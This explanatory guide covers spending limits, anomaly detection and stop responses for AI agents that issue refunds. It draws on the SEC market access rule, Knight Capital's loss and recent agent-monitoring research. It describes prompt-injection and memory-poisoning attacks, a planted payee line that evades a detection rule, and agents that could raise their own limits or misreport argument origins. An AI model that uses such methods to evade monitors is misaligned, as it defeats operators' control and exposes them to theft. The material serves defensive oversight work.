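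Stripe also provides payment cards for agents, including single-use cards that stop working after one task (*Issuing for agents*). Stripe checks a card's spending limits before it approves an authorisation. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, new cards have a default limit of $500 a day, but the running total can lag by up to 30 seconds. An agent that made ten $100 purchases within a few seconds might therefore spend $1,000. Tips and fees added later can also take spending over the limit.

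Stripe does not apply the limits again at capture. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that capturing an approved authorisation always succeeds, even if the card is no longer active. Hotels and airlines can capture a payment up to 31 days after authorisation, so an operator who blocks an agent's card today may still be charged next month. Stripe records a refund as a separate transaction and sometimes cannot match it to the original purchase.

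Card networks are adding their own controls. According to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Mastercard and Visa supply tokens limited to what the customer intended, and the network handles verification and authorisation.

### A wallet with programmable limits

Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, offers agents a wallet with caps per transaction, day, week and month. Circle checks each request when the agent submits it and rejects any that exceeds a cap. Without custom limits, the wallet can move 100 USDC a month. To change a limit, someone must enter a code that Circle emails to the address used for the agent's session. The operator therefore has to keep the agent out of that mailbox, or the agent could raise its own limits.

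The nearest equivalent to a pending authorisation is an approval, which lets another program withdraw up to a stated amount later. Circle counts the full amount against the allowance when the agent submits the approval. But a new policy does not cancel old approvals, and a program that holds one can withdraw the money without going through Circle. Circle gives no rule for restoring the allowance after a refund.

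AP2, Stripe's tokens and cards, and Circle's wallet all limit what an agent spends as a buyer. The support agent pays refunds for a seller, so those limits don't restrict it. The shop has to enforce its $100 and $1,500 caps in its own gateway, preferably with a second limit at the payment service.

### Limits before a trade

Stockbrokers needed similar controls long before AI agents, because automated trading can build up losses faster than staff can respond. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject orders over a preset financial limit, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable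 price or size.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires automated controls that act before an order reaches the exchange. Brokers must count orders as they are entered, because exposure can build up very quickly. The SEC rejected one commenter's proposal to count only completed trades. Brokers may discount orders that are unlikely to result in a trade, provided they keep checking their estimates. The shop has little reason to count refunds at less than their full value, since the payment service will carry out nearly every refund the gateway forwards.

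A broker can divide a $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it cannot raise one exchange's portion even if another's is unused. The shop would have to split its daily cap the same way if it used two payment services with separate counters.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC objected to letting customers run them because a customer would be "policing itself". The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a broker cannot let even an affiliated broker adjust them. An agent that sets the maximum on its own payment token has the kind of control the rule denies to customers.

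The rule remains relevant to brokers that adopt agents. FINRA (2025), which oversees US brokers, gave it a chapter in its latest annual report. FINRA also suggests in the report that firms may need to track the actions of autonomous AI agents and restrict the agents' access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

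The router still contained an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped this function once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so orders with that setting activated it again on the eighth server.

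After the market opened, that server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so the damage came from their number rather than their size, as with a loop of $30 refunds. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

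Knight had several checks and warnings, but none stopped the orders:

| Check or warning | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Error checks on incoming orders | They ran before the router, where the fault occurred |
| A price limit of 9.5 per cent above or below the market | It did not limit quantity, and it did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that had not yet resulted in trades |
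| A $2 million limit on the account that received the unmatched trades | Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, displayed no limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind during heavy trading |
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

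Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the $2 million limit would have taken effect within about a second if it had blocked orders. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The support agent's gateway can make a similar comparison by matching each refund to an order and refusing to refund the same item twice.

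Staff could see the position growing but did not know the cause. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the number of unwanted orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. In that review, it mostly listed existing checks and confirmed they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An earlier fault had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices. Knight changed the system involved but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in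 what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

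## Detecting unusual patterns of action

A thief who stays within the shop's daily limits may still take refunds that differ from the agent's usual ones. The stolen refunds might go to newly added cards, for example, or be issued without any message from a customer. An anomaly detector raises an alert when it finds such differences, and the alert can shorten the theft if someone reads it and has reason to believe it.

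### What a gateway can record

A gateway does not receive the model's reasoning. It does handle every call and reply, which gives a detector plenty to work with:

| Record | Unusual value for the support agent | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | A tool it has never called before | Injected instructions |
| Arguments | Many refunds of $99, just under the cap | A thief who has found the cap |
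| Target | The same ticket 30 times | A loop |
| Order of calls | A refund with no order lookup before it | A stolen credential |
| Timing | One call every two seconds, all night | A loop or a script |
| Errors | Dozens of order numbers that don't exist | Guessing |
| Rows changed | 40,000 instead of one | A missing condition in a database command |
| Cost | 50 cents per model call instead of two | Growing context |

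The model gateway supplies the cost of model calls, and the tool gateway supplies the rest of the data. A detector can tolerate a few missing records, so it can use an audit log such as WriteGuard's, even though a counter should not.

The arguments and replies in tool calls are more useful for detecting attacks than the other records. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 605 ordinary and 3,797 attacked MCP sessions, then tested them on tasks excluded from training. The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers given only tool names, reply lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored about 0.64. Those given the text of the arguments and replies scored from about 0.89 to 0.975. Most of the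 attacks changed what the calls contained rather than which tools the agent called. The high scores may be partly an artefact, because the attacked sessions all came from one model and the ordinary ones from eight.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that checked only the sequence of operations, such as reading from memory and then sending an email, and not their arguments. It raised false alarms in 41.2 per cent of 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that leaks data, and only the recipient differs.

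For detectors that depend on an agent's history, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after and trust domain, which separates trusted from untrusted content. A gateway can record most of these itself, but it may need the target system to supply the state before and after a write.

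Some failures leave nothing unusual in any of these fields. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can finish a task without an error and still get it wrong. If the support agent reads the right order, misjudges the refund policy and closes the ticket, the log looks normal.

### A fixed threshold and a moving average

The simplest detector is a fixed threshold. The shop might set an alert at 150 ticket updates in an hour, above the agent's normal maximum of 120 and below its limit of 200. A looping agent that requests an update every two seconds makes 150 requests in five minutes. The detector should count refused requests too, because it would take about 43 minutes to reach 150 if it counted only the updates that the token bucket allows through.

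A fixed threshold is easy to explain to the person who receives the alert, but it doesn't vary with the time of day. If the threshold is above 100 updates an hour, an attacker could make 100 updates between 3 and 4 a.m. without triggering an alert, even if the agent normally makes ten in that hour.

A moving average adjusts to recent activity. After each period, the detector updates the average:

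new average = λ × latest count + (1 − λ) × old average

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average responds. The detector raises an alert when the latest count differs from the old average by more than k standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of ordinary variation. Suppose the support agent averages 25 refunds a day with a standard deviation of 5, and the shop sets k to 3. The detector then raises an alert below 10 refunds or above 40.

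The weakness is that the average also adjusts to bad activity. If the agent pays 45 refunds one day and λ is 0.25, the detector raises an alert and moves the average up to 30. A second day of 45 refunds then falls within the band and raises no alert. The shop can avoid this by leaving suspicious days out of the average until someone has checked them.

A patient thief can still raise the average gradually. If he adds two refunds on the first day, four on the second, six on the third and so on, the daily count never gets more than eight above the average. By day 12 he is taking 24 refunds a day, and the agent's refunds total $1,470, just under the daily cap. Also comparing the count with a fixed past month that staff have reviewed would raise an alert on day 8.

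Ordinary cycles need separate averages too. A shop that gets most of its complaints on Mondays should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

### A joint distance over several measures

Two measures can each look normal while their combination does not. The Mahalanobis distance tests a whole set of measures at once and allows for how they usually vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of today's measures, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is a table of how much each one varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two measures, the formula reduces to

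D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the average and ρ is the correlation between the two.

Suppose the support agent averages 1,000 ticket updates a day with a standard deviation of 150, and daily refunds and updates have a correlation of 0.8. On a busy day it makes 1,300 updates and 35 refunds, both two standard deviations above average, and D² is 4.4. On another day it makes 700 updates and 35 refunds, and D² is 40. If the measures follow a bell curve, D² exceeds 9.2 on about one normal day in a hundred, so an alert set at that value would flag the second day but not the first. A moving-average band of three standard deviations would flag neither day.

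D² is harder to act on than a simple count. The recipient learns very little from an alert that reads "distance 40", so the alert should also list the measures that contributed most to the distance.

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines moving averages with this distance and compares the combination with simpler detectors. It tests them on simulated workflows with four kinds of inserted fault, such as sudden cost rises and "goal drift", in which agents depart from their instructions. The delays and the first column of false alarms are for goal drift, averaged over ten runs. The last column covers all four kinds of fault, with each detector set to catch 95 per cent of them.

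| Detector | Delay | False alarms | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| Moving averages | 9.8 s | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Joint distance | 10.1 s | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| Combination | 5.6 s | 0.9% | 7.5% |

This is an early result. Shukla, the sole author, simulated both the normal activity and the faults. The work also used two weeks of logs from a real office assistant, but the delays in the table come from the simulation. Elsewhere Shukla gives the improvement over fixed thresholds as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds, which does not match the 6.7 seconds in the table. A gateway would not receive some of the measures, such as user feedback. The combination plausibly works best, but an operator should not plan around a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent, especially since it rises to 7.5 per cent when the detector has to catch nearly everything.

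### A model of normal call sequences

None of these detectors uses the order of calls. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build a small map of which activity normally follows which. They label each step of a recorded run with an activity, such as the name of the tool it called, and combine the runs into a tree where runs that begin with the same activities share a branch. They then merge all points reached by the same activity into one state and usually drop any transition that occurred only once. Across twelve public datasets, the maps had between 7 and 43 states and took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

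The map also gives each next step a probability. Suppose the support agent has five tools and has called `find_order` 1,000 times. The next call was `check_eligibility` 950 times, `update_ticket` 45 times and `read_ticket` 5 times. Cho and colleagues add one to each count so that no step has a probability of zero. The chance of `check_eligibility` is therefore 951/1,005, and the chance of going straight to `issue_refund` is 1/1,005. A detector can convert each probability to surprise by taking its −log₂. The usual step has a surprise of 0.08 bits, and the refund without an eligibility check has a surprise of 10 bits.

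The map depends only on the previous call, so it can't detect repetition. A thief could look up an order, check its eligibility and then pay himself fifty times in a row without leaving the normal path, so the gateway also needs to count how often the sequence repeats.

Cho and colleagues also used their maps to predict failure. Their monitor raised an alarm when a run kept repeating a few activities. On SWE-agent, a coding agent that tries to fix reported software faults, it caught 95.5 per cent of the failed runs (recall), and 85.9 per cent of the runs it flagged did fail (precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.904.

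That high score is weak evidence that the monitor can detect failures, because 84.3 per cent of the runs failed and a monitor that flagged every run would score 0.914. Lift, the precision divided by the overall failure rate, was only 1.02, so a flagged run was barely more likely to fail than one picked at random. Out of 1,000 runs with these rates, the monitor would flag 937, including 132 of the 157 that would succeed.

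The result was no better on tau2-bench retail, a simulation of retail customer service and the dataset closest to the invented shop. The lift there was 0.95, which means flagged runs failed slightly less often than the rest. Repetition also isn't a sign of trouble in every setting. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on the web tasks in WebArena, successful runs looped more.

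A much stricter threshold gave a more useful result on SWE-agent. It caught only 11.3 per cent of the failures but raised no false alarms. However, only about 63 of the roughly 400 test runs succeeded, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5 per cent.

### Building a baseline and keeping it current

A new agent has no history to compare its actions with, so for the first weeks the shop has to rely on fixed thresholds taken from the business, such as the number of refunds human clerks used to pay. The other detectors run during this time without sending alerts. Shukla recommends setting these detectors' sensitivity using a quiet period of normal operation.

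Cho and colleagues give a way to estimate how long this takes for a sequence map. If the map has r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of sessions, then to observe all of them with probability 1 − δ, the operator needs about

N = (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

sessions. For 12 transitions that each appear in at least 1 per cent of sessions, and a 95 per cent chance of observing them all, N is 548. A support agent with 40 sessions a day would need two weeks. The formula assumes that sessions are independent, and the researchers found that real ones raised the number by about 11 per cent. It also doesn't cover rarer events, such as a product recall, and it assumes that nobody was stealing during those two weeks. Staff should check a sample of the sessions before treating them as normal.

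Legitimate work can also look like an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) attributes most false alarms in live systems to such work, including emergency repairs, product launches and nightly backups. It adds this work to simulated logs so that researchers can trace each false alarm to its cause. In the shop, a sale, a lost delivery van or the nightly clean-up of old tickets could cause similar false alarms. A calendar of planned events, kept where the agent cannot edit it, would let staff explain many alerts quickly.

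An update to the model or the prompt can suddenly make the baseline wrong. A new model might look up each order twice before refunding it, which is harmless but could trigger an alert. It is worse if the agent becomes slightly too generous with refunds but stays inside the old band, because the change may go unnoticed. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that suppliers sometimes change hosted models without notice, and that the usual effect is a small error repeated across many interactions. It rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest case, since nobody can tell which change altered the behaviour. The shop should test each change separately before testing them together.

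*RADE* (2026) offers a simple statistic for such tests:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

To estimate D, the share of tickets whose outcome changes between versions, the shop could run 500 stored tickets through both versions in a test system and compare whether each version refunds, refuses or passes the ticket to a person. If 30 outcomes differ, D is 6 per cent, and staff should read those 30 tickets. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the shop should first run the old version twice to find out how often its outcomes differ between runs. D also misses changes within an outcome, such as a $30 refund that becomes a $300 refund.

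Part of the old baseline may still be useful after a change of model. Cho and colleagues found that a single map built from four models' runs on tau2-bench fitted each model perfectly, probably because the tools and tasks shape the order of calls more than the model does. Failure prediction transferred less well. A predictor trained on one model's runs scored 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others, on the same scale Zavrak used. An operator can therefore keep the map as a starting point but should set the alert thresholds again.

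### Rules that need no baseline

An operator could avoid baselines by writing rules that apply to any agent. Kekatos and colleagues tested five such rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They used existing software for monitoring event logs to check recorded runs from public test sets, rather than running agents themselves.

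The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent) in AgentDojo, a test set in which attackers plant instructions in text that agents read. They flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8 per cent) in STAC, where each attack combines calls that are harmless individually. But they also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs (29.3 per cent). With so few benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between 22 and 38 per cent.

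The false alarms are due more to the data than to the rules. In AgentDojo the user speaks only once, to state the task, so no run contains an approval and the rules flag every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves payments, they caught 97.4 per cent of attacks but also flagged 79.2 per cent of benign runs. If the support agent paid refunds without recorded approvals, the rule on moving money would likewise flag all 25 of them every day.

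A narrower rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier data. Compared with the general rule on moving money, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 benign runs, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. In a test attack, planting one line that was formatted like account data and named the thief's account cleared 94 per cent of the runs the rule had flagged. Accepting only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made stopped the attack without changing detection. For the shop, the equivalent is to compare the card on each refund with the card that the payment service returns for that order, and to ignore any card number in the customer's message.

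*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns such patterns from past runs instead of relying on handwritten ones. It records where each argument came from and classifies each action by its place in the run and the origin of its arguments. It checks doubtful cases first against a list of known values and then with a language model. On AgentDojo and a similar test set, it blocked 94.3 per cent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 per cent of benign runs. A gateway could not do the same without help from the agent's program, because the agent itself reports where the arguments came from, and an injected agent might report their origins wrongly.

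### Ten harmful sessions in ten thousand

Public test sets contain many attacks, but harmful sessions should be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a large company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the others.

| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | About 100 |
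| Total | 10,000 | About 109 |

Of the 109 daily alerts, 9 are real, or about 8 per cent. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 18 hours of work a day to find nine harmful sessions. To make half the alerts real, it would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.09 per cent.

Most published detectors are far from that. The same company would get about 9 real alerts and 490 false ones a day at Agent-Sentry's rates, and 7 real alerts and more than 2,900 false ones with the five general rules. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

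It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is given per call or per session. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of calls, a harmless session of 20 calls has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured this effect in detectors that search tool replies for injected instructions. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1 per cent of harmless replies in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1 per cent of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails. A supplier's figures for ordinary text therefore can't be used to predict how a detector will behave on an agent's traffic, so the shop should measure the rate on its own logs.

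A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it passes 90 per cent of the real alerts and only 10 per cent of the false ones, the company's 109 alerts fall to about 18, of which 8 are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, because two detectors that both react to high volume will both raise a false alarm on the first day of a sale.

If eleven of every twelve alerts are false, staff will soon read the real one less carefully too. This problem, called alert fatigue, gets worse as more alerts are sent. Grouping alerts by cause helps, since 40 alerts caused by one sale need only one investigation.

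### How late an alert arrives

A correct alert can still come too late. The delay includes the time it takes for data to arrive, for the detector to collect enough of it, and for a person to read the alert and act.

Billing data can arrive hours after the spending. In the earlier example, a fault makes the support agent attach a product manual to every model call and spend $180 an hour. If the supplier's cost figures lag by eight hours, the shop has lost $1,440 before its detector receives any sign of the fault. The model gateway calculates the cost of each call when the call ends, so a detector that uses those records can react within minutes. The supplier's figures are still useful for checking the gateway's prices.

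Detectors also differ in how much of a session they need. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended, which is useful for an investigation but too late to prevent the loss. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, the alarm came only at that call. A daily refund count is also delayed, so the shop needs a count over a shorter window as well to catch a loop.

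After a detector raises an alert, the longest delay is often the wait for a person to respond. Suppose the earlier fault, in which the agent pays ten wrong $30 refunds an hour, starts at 2 a.m. and the detector raises an alert five minutes later. If the alert wakes someone who stops the agent at 2:20 a.m., the shop loses about $100. If it goes to an inbox that staff open at 8 a.m., the loss reaches the $1,500 daily cap at 7 a.m., an hour before anyone reads the alert.

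The time gained by faster detection is small compared with the time a person may take to respond. If a looping agent pays a refund every two seconds, the 6.7 seconds that Shukla's combination gained over fixed thresholds would prevent three or four refunds. A person who takes ten minutes to respond allows time for another 300. At that rate, the daily cap takes effect after 100 seconds, and only an automatic response to the alert could stop the agent sooner.

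### Paging a person or pausing the agent

Some alerts should page a person on duty, who has to respond, while others should make the gateway pause the agent without waiting for anyone. The two need different levels of confidence because their mistakes affect different people in different ways. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a detector for unapproved agents on staff computers, estimates that a false alarm sent to a security analyst takes a few minutes to handle. It also warns that a detector that fires on routine work loses the trust of the people it wrongly interrupts within a day. That warning is the developers' judgement rather than a measurement, but customers whose refunds stop halfway because the gateway paused an agent are unlikely to be more patient.

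A rough rule compares the two kinds of cost. Let q be the share of a detector's alerts that are real, H the harm that an immediate pause prevents while a person is on the way, and C the cost of pausing a harmless session. Pausing is worthwhile if

q × H > (1 − q) × C

In the example with 9 real alerts and 100 false ones, pausing the agent is worthwhile only if H is more than 11 times C. If a mistaken pause costs the shop $5 in staff time and goodwill, the shop should pause the agent only when waiting could cost more than about $55. A burst of refunds heading for the $1,500 cap justifies a pause, but a single doubtful $30 refund can wait for a person to review it.

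Cho and colleagues suggest a similar division for their monitor. They would use a strict threshold, which raised no false alarms, for automatic action such as resetting the agent, and a looser one for alerting a person. The looser threshold caught 85.2 per cent of failures with a precision of 86.4 per cent. Since 84.3 per cent of all runs failed, the looser alert would give that person almost no new information.

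An alert should identify the agent and session, list the last few calls, give the measure that triggered it and its normal range, and explain how to stop the session, so the recipient can decide quickly. It should also have a deadline for acknowledgment. If nobody acknowledges a refund alert within ten minutes, for example, the gateway can page a second person or pause refunds until someone answers.

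## Choosing what happens when a limit is reached

Refusing one extra ticket update barely affects the shop, but revoking the support agent's credentials on a busy afternoon leaves every waiting customer without a reply. The operator has to choose the response to each limit in advance, because there is no time to decide once an agent is looping.

### Six responses

| Response | Case it suits | Cost of a false alarm | Who can lift it |
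|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A short burst of legitimate work | Customers wait longer | Nobody needs to, as it ends with the burst |
| Refuse the call | Too many calls to one tool | The agent has to try later or leave a task unfinished | The gateway, once the limit allows another call |
| Queue for approval | A rare, costly write, such as a $300 refund | A delay, plus a reviewer's time | A person with authority over that kind of write |
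| Switch to read-only | Suspected prompt injection | The agent can answer questions but change nothing | The agent's owner, after checking its recent writes |
| Pause the session | A loop or an odd sequence of calls in one task | One task stops halfway | The person on duty |
| Revoke the credentials | A stolen key | Everything that uses the key stops | Security staff, by issuing a new key |

Queuing for approval works only if reviewers read the requests. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them by reflex. They recommend sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocking the dangerous ones, allowing the low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person. The shop could allow ticket updates, send any refund above $100 to a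 manager and block the deletion of customer accounts.

An approval should also cover only the write the person saw. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to the exact call, its arguments and the state of the records at that moment, and accepts it only once. If the agent changes a $300 refund to $350 after approval, it has to ask again.

How much read-only mode reduces an agent's usefulness depends on its job. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on tasks in seven fields, with a policy that allowed reads but no writes. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely needed a write, it stayed at about 75 per cent. Read-only mode also does not block harmful text. In customer service and travel, attacks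 that worked through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent without the policy. A hijacked support agent in read-only mode could still promise customers refunds that the shop does not owe.

A pause has to apply to work already under way. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes interrupting a 30-second command in a program that runs agents. The program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three tests. Joshi also wants a stop to reach sub-agents and withdraw open approval requests, because otherwise a late click on "allow" could still run the step. When a gateway pauses a session, it should give the person on duty a list of the forwarded writes still in progress.

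### PayPal's blocks and pauses

PayPal's gateway can respond to spending above a threshold with a block or a pause. Sasidharan and colleagues explain that the gateway checks the person's spending so far on every request to recalculate a block, so the block ends by itself when a new day, week or month begins. A pause lasts a fixed number of hours and happens at most once per rule in each period. After a pause, the person can keep working even if their spending is still above the threshold.

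A pause of this kind is therefore a warning rather than a cap. Suppose the shop pauses refunds for two hours when the day's total reaches $1,000 and blocks them at $1,500. If the agent reaches $1,000 at 11 a.m., it can start again at 1 p.m. and pay another $500. Without the block, it could keep paying refunds after 1 p.m. with no limit.

Employees can plan around blocks and pauses that end automatically, but a looping agent would resume its loop as soon as the gateway let it. If the shop suspects a fault, the pause should last until a person lifts it.

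At PayPal, a business unit administrator can ask for a higher cap. A platform administrator decides unless the platform allows automatic approval, and nobody can approve their own request. The approval can be tied to the version that the reviewer read, so that it doesn't cover later edits. In the shop, the support manager could ask for a higher refund cap and the finance manager could approve it for one day.

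### A job that stops after 50 of 80 updates

Suppose the shop wants to move 80 parcels from delivery run A to run B so that it can cancel van A. The support agent has to update 80 tickets, but the shop allows only 50 updates per session. The gateway stops the agent when 50 parcels are on run B and 30 are still on run A. The shop now needs both vans, though it would have needed only one if the job had finished or never started.

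The shop can complete the job, compensate for it with new updates that reverse the old ones, or roll it back by discarding the changes before they take effect.

| Choice | What happens to the tickets | What the gateway must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The other 30 move to run B | The approved list of 80, the outcome of each update and its idempotency key |
| Compensate | The 50 move back to run A | Each ticket's old value, its version after the update, the order of updates and the action that reverses each one |
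| Roll back | None of the 50 changes ever takes effect | The held-back changes, or the identifier of an open database transaction |

Completing the job makes sense if the job was right and the limit was too low. A manager can allow 30 more updates for this job alone. The agent should then continue from where it stopped rather than start again from the first ticket. Moving a ticket twice is harmless, but issuing 50 refunds twice would cost the shop an extra $1,500.

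An update is hard to handle when nobody knows its outcome. If the fiftieth update timed out, the gateway has 49 confirmed changes and one uncertain one, and as with a timed-out refund, checking the ticket may not show whether the update went through. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, add that the lookup may be out of date, and that an idempotency key makes a retry safe only until the service stops storing it. The gateway therefore has to record when each key expires and any maximum delay the service guarantees before a lookup shows a change.

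Compensating suits a job that was wrong from the start, such as when the agent picked the wrong delivery run. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each call with its inputs, result and status. If a task fails beyond repair, the software works backward through the log and runs the action that reverses each completed call. To reverse a flight booking, it calls the cancellation tool with the confirmation number from the log. On complex problems, this was at least 1.5 times better in both time and token use than letting a language model plan the recovery.

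If RAC finds no reversing action for a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects, which is risky. A payment gateway should instead treat the call as having had side effects and pass the case to a person.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. A ticket update is compensable. An email to a customer is partly compensable, because a shop can send a correction but cannot make the customer forget the first message. A paid refund is non-compensable, because the shop can only ask for the money back.

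Even a ticket update can be hard to reverse if someone else has changed the ticket since. For example, if the agent moves ticket 12 from run A to run B and a clerk then moves it to run C, returning it to run A would undo the clerk's work. The gateway should reverse an update only if the ticket's version number has not changed since the agent's update.

Rolling back leaves the least to repair, but the shop has to arrange it before the first update. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the whole task is ready. In tests with failed tasks, it discarded the staged changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds. The shop can no longer roll back the 50 updates once the ticket system has shown them to staff. Outside services rarely offer rollback. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed, only 27 included any form of it.

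The shop could avoid the problem by having the agent submit its list of 80 updates first. The gateway could then set aside 80 permits or refuse the job before any ticket changed.

After an unexpected stop, ordinary software should choose the recovery steps. Zhu and colleagues gave two small language models 58 matched cases of timeouts and partly finished work. The models safely completed 30 cases when a planning program recommended each next step, but only 9 when they had the same evidence and no recommendation. A separate check blocked unsafe steps in both setups. The planner had a list of every way each service might behave, which the shop would not have. In tests without a language model, the planner and fixed rules with the same information each completed 28 of 37 cases.

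A person has to handle the remaining cases. Zhu and colleagues recommend a handoff record that lists the original requests, known effects, uncertain outcomes, unfinished work, permitted next steps and resources already used.

### A recovery budget that nobody can refill

Bounded Autonomy, the system that gives each part of a task its own budget, lets an agent resume some interrupted work without waiting for a person. Chen and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of a run's tokens for recovery. All parts of the task share this pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts. Nothing refills the pool, because an attacker could otherwise get more tokens by causing repeated interruptions. If the shop ran the support agent on a $10 budget, $9 would go to ordinary work and $1 to recovery. At the earlier price of $0.11 a call, with $0.20 reserved each time, the $1 would pay for eight calls.

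Before each attempt, the system checks what has already happened. It keeps completed writes, allows retries of writes it can confirm never ran, and refuses to repeat those whose outcome it cannot determine. It then gives the model a new conversation built from verified records, without the text it had withheld as suspect.

Chen and colleagues compared the system with and without recovery, using a Qwen model and combining all strengths of each attack:

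| Attack | Task success without recovery | Task success with recovery | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Useless text added to the conversation | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Oversized tool output | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeout errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Recovery more than doubled success under the first two attacks, so simply stopping the agent when it reaches its budget leaves many tasks unfinished that it could have completed. But recovery doesn't always make up for the interruption, as the earlier result for the heaviest context attack showed. The test also left out the hardest kind of failure, a write that goes through despite an error, because its false timeouts stopped calls before they reached the tool.

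### What the refusal should tell the agent

An agent that hits a firm limit should stop and report it, but common agent software leaves that choice to the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three common ways of running agents, including OpenAI's and LangChain's. In all three, the model decides whether to retry a failed tool call, and the error message is its main source of information.

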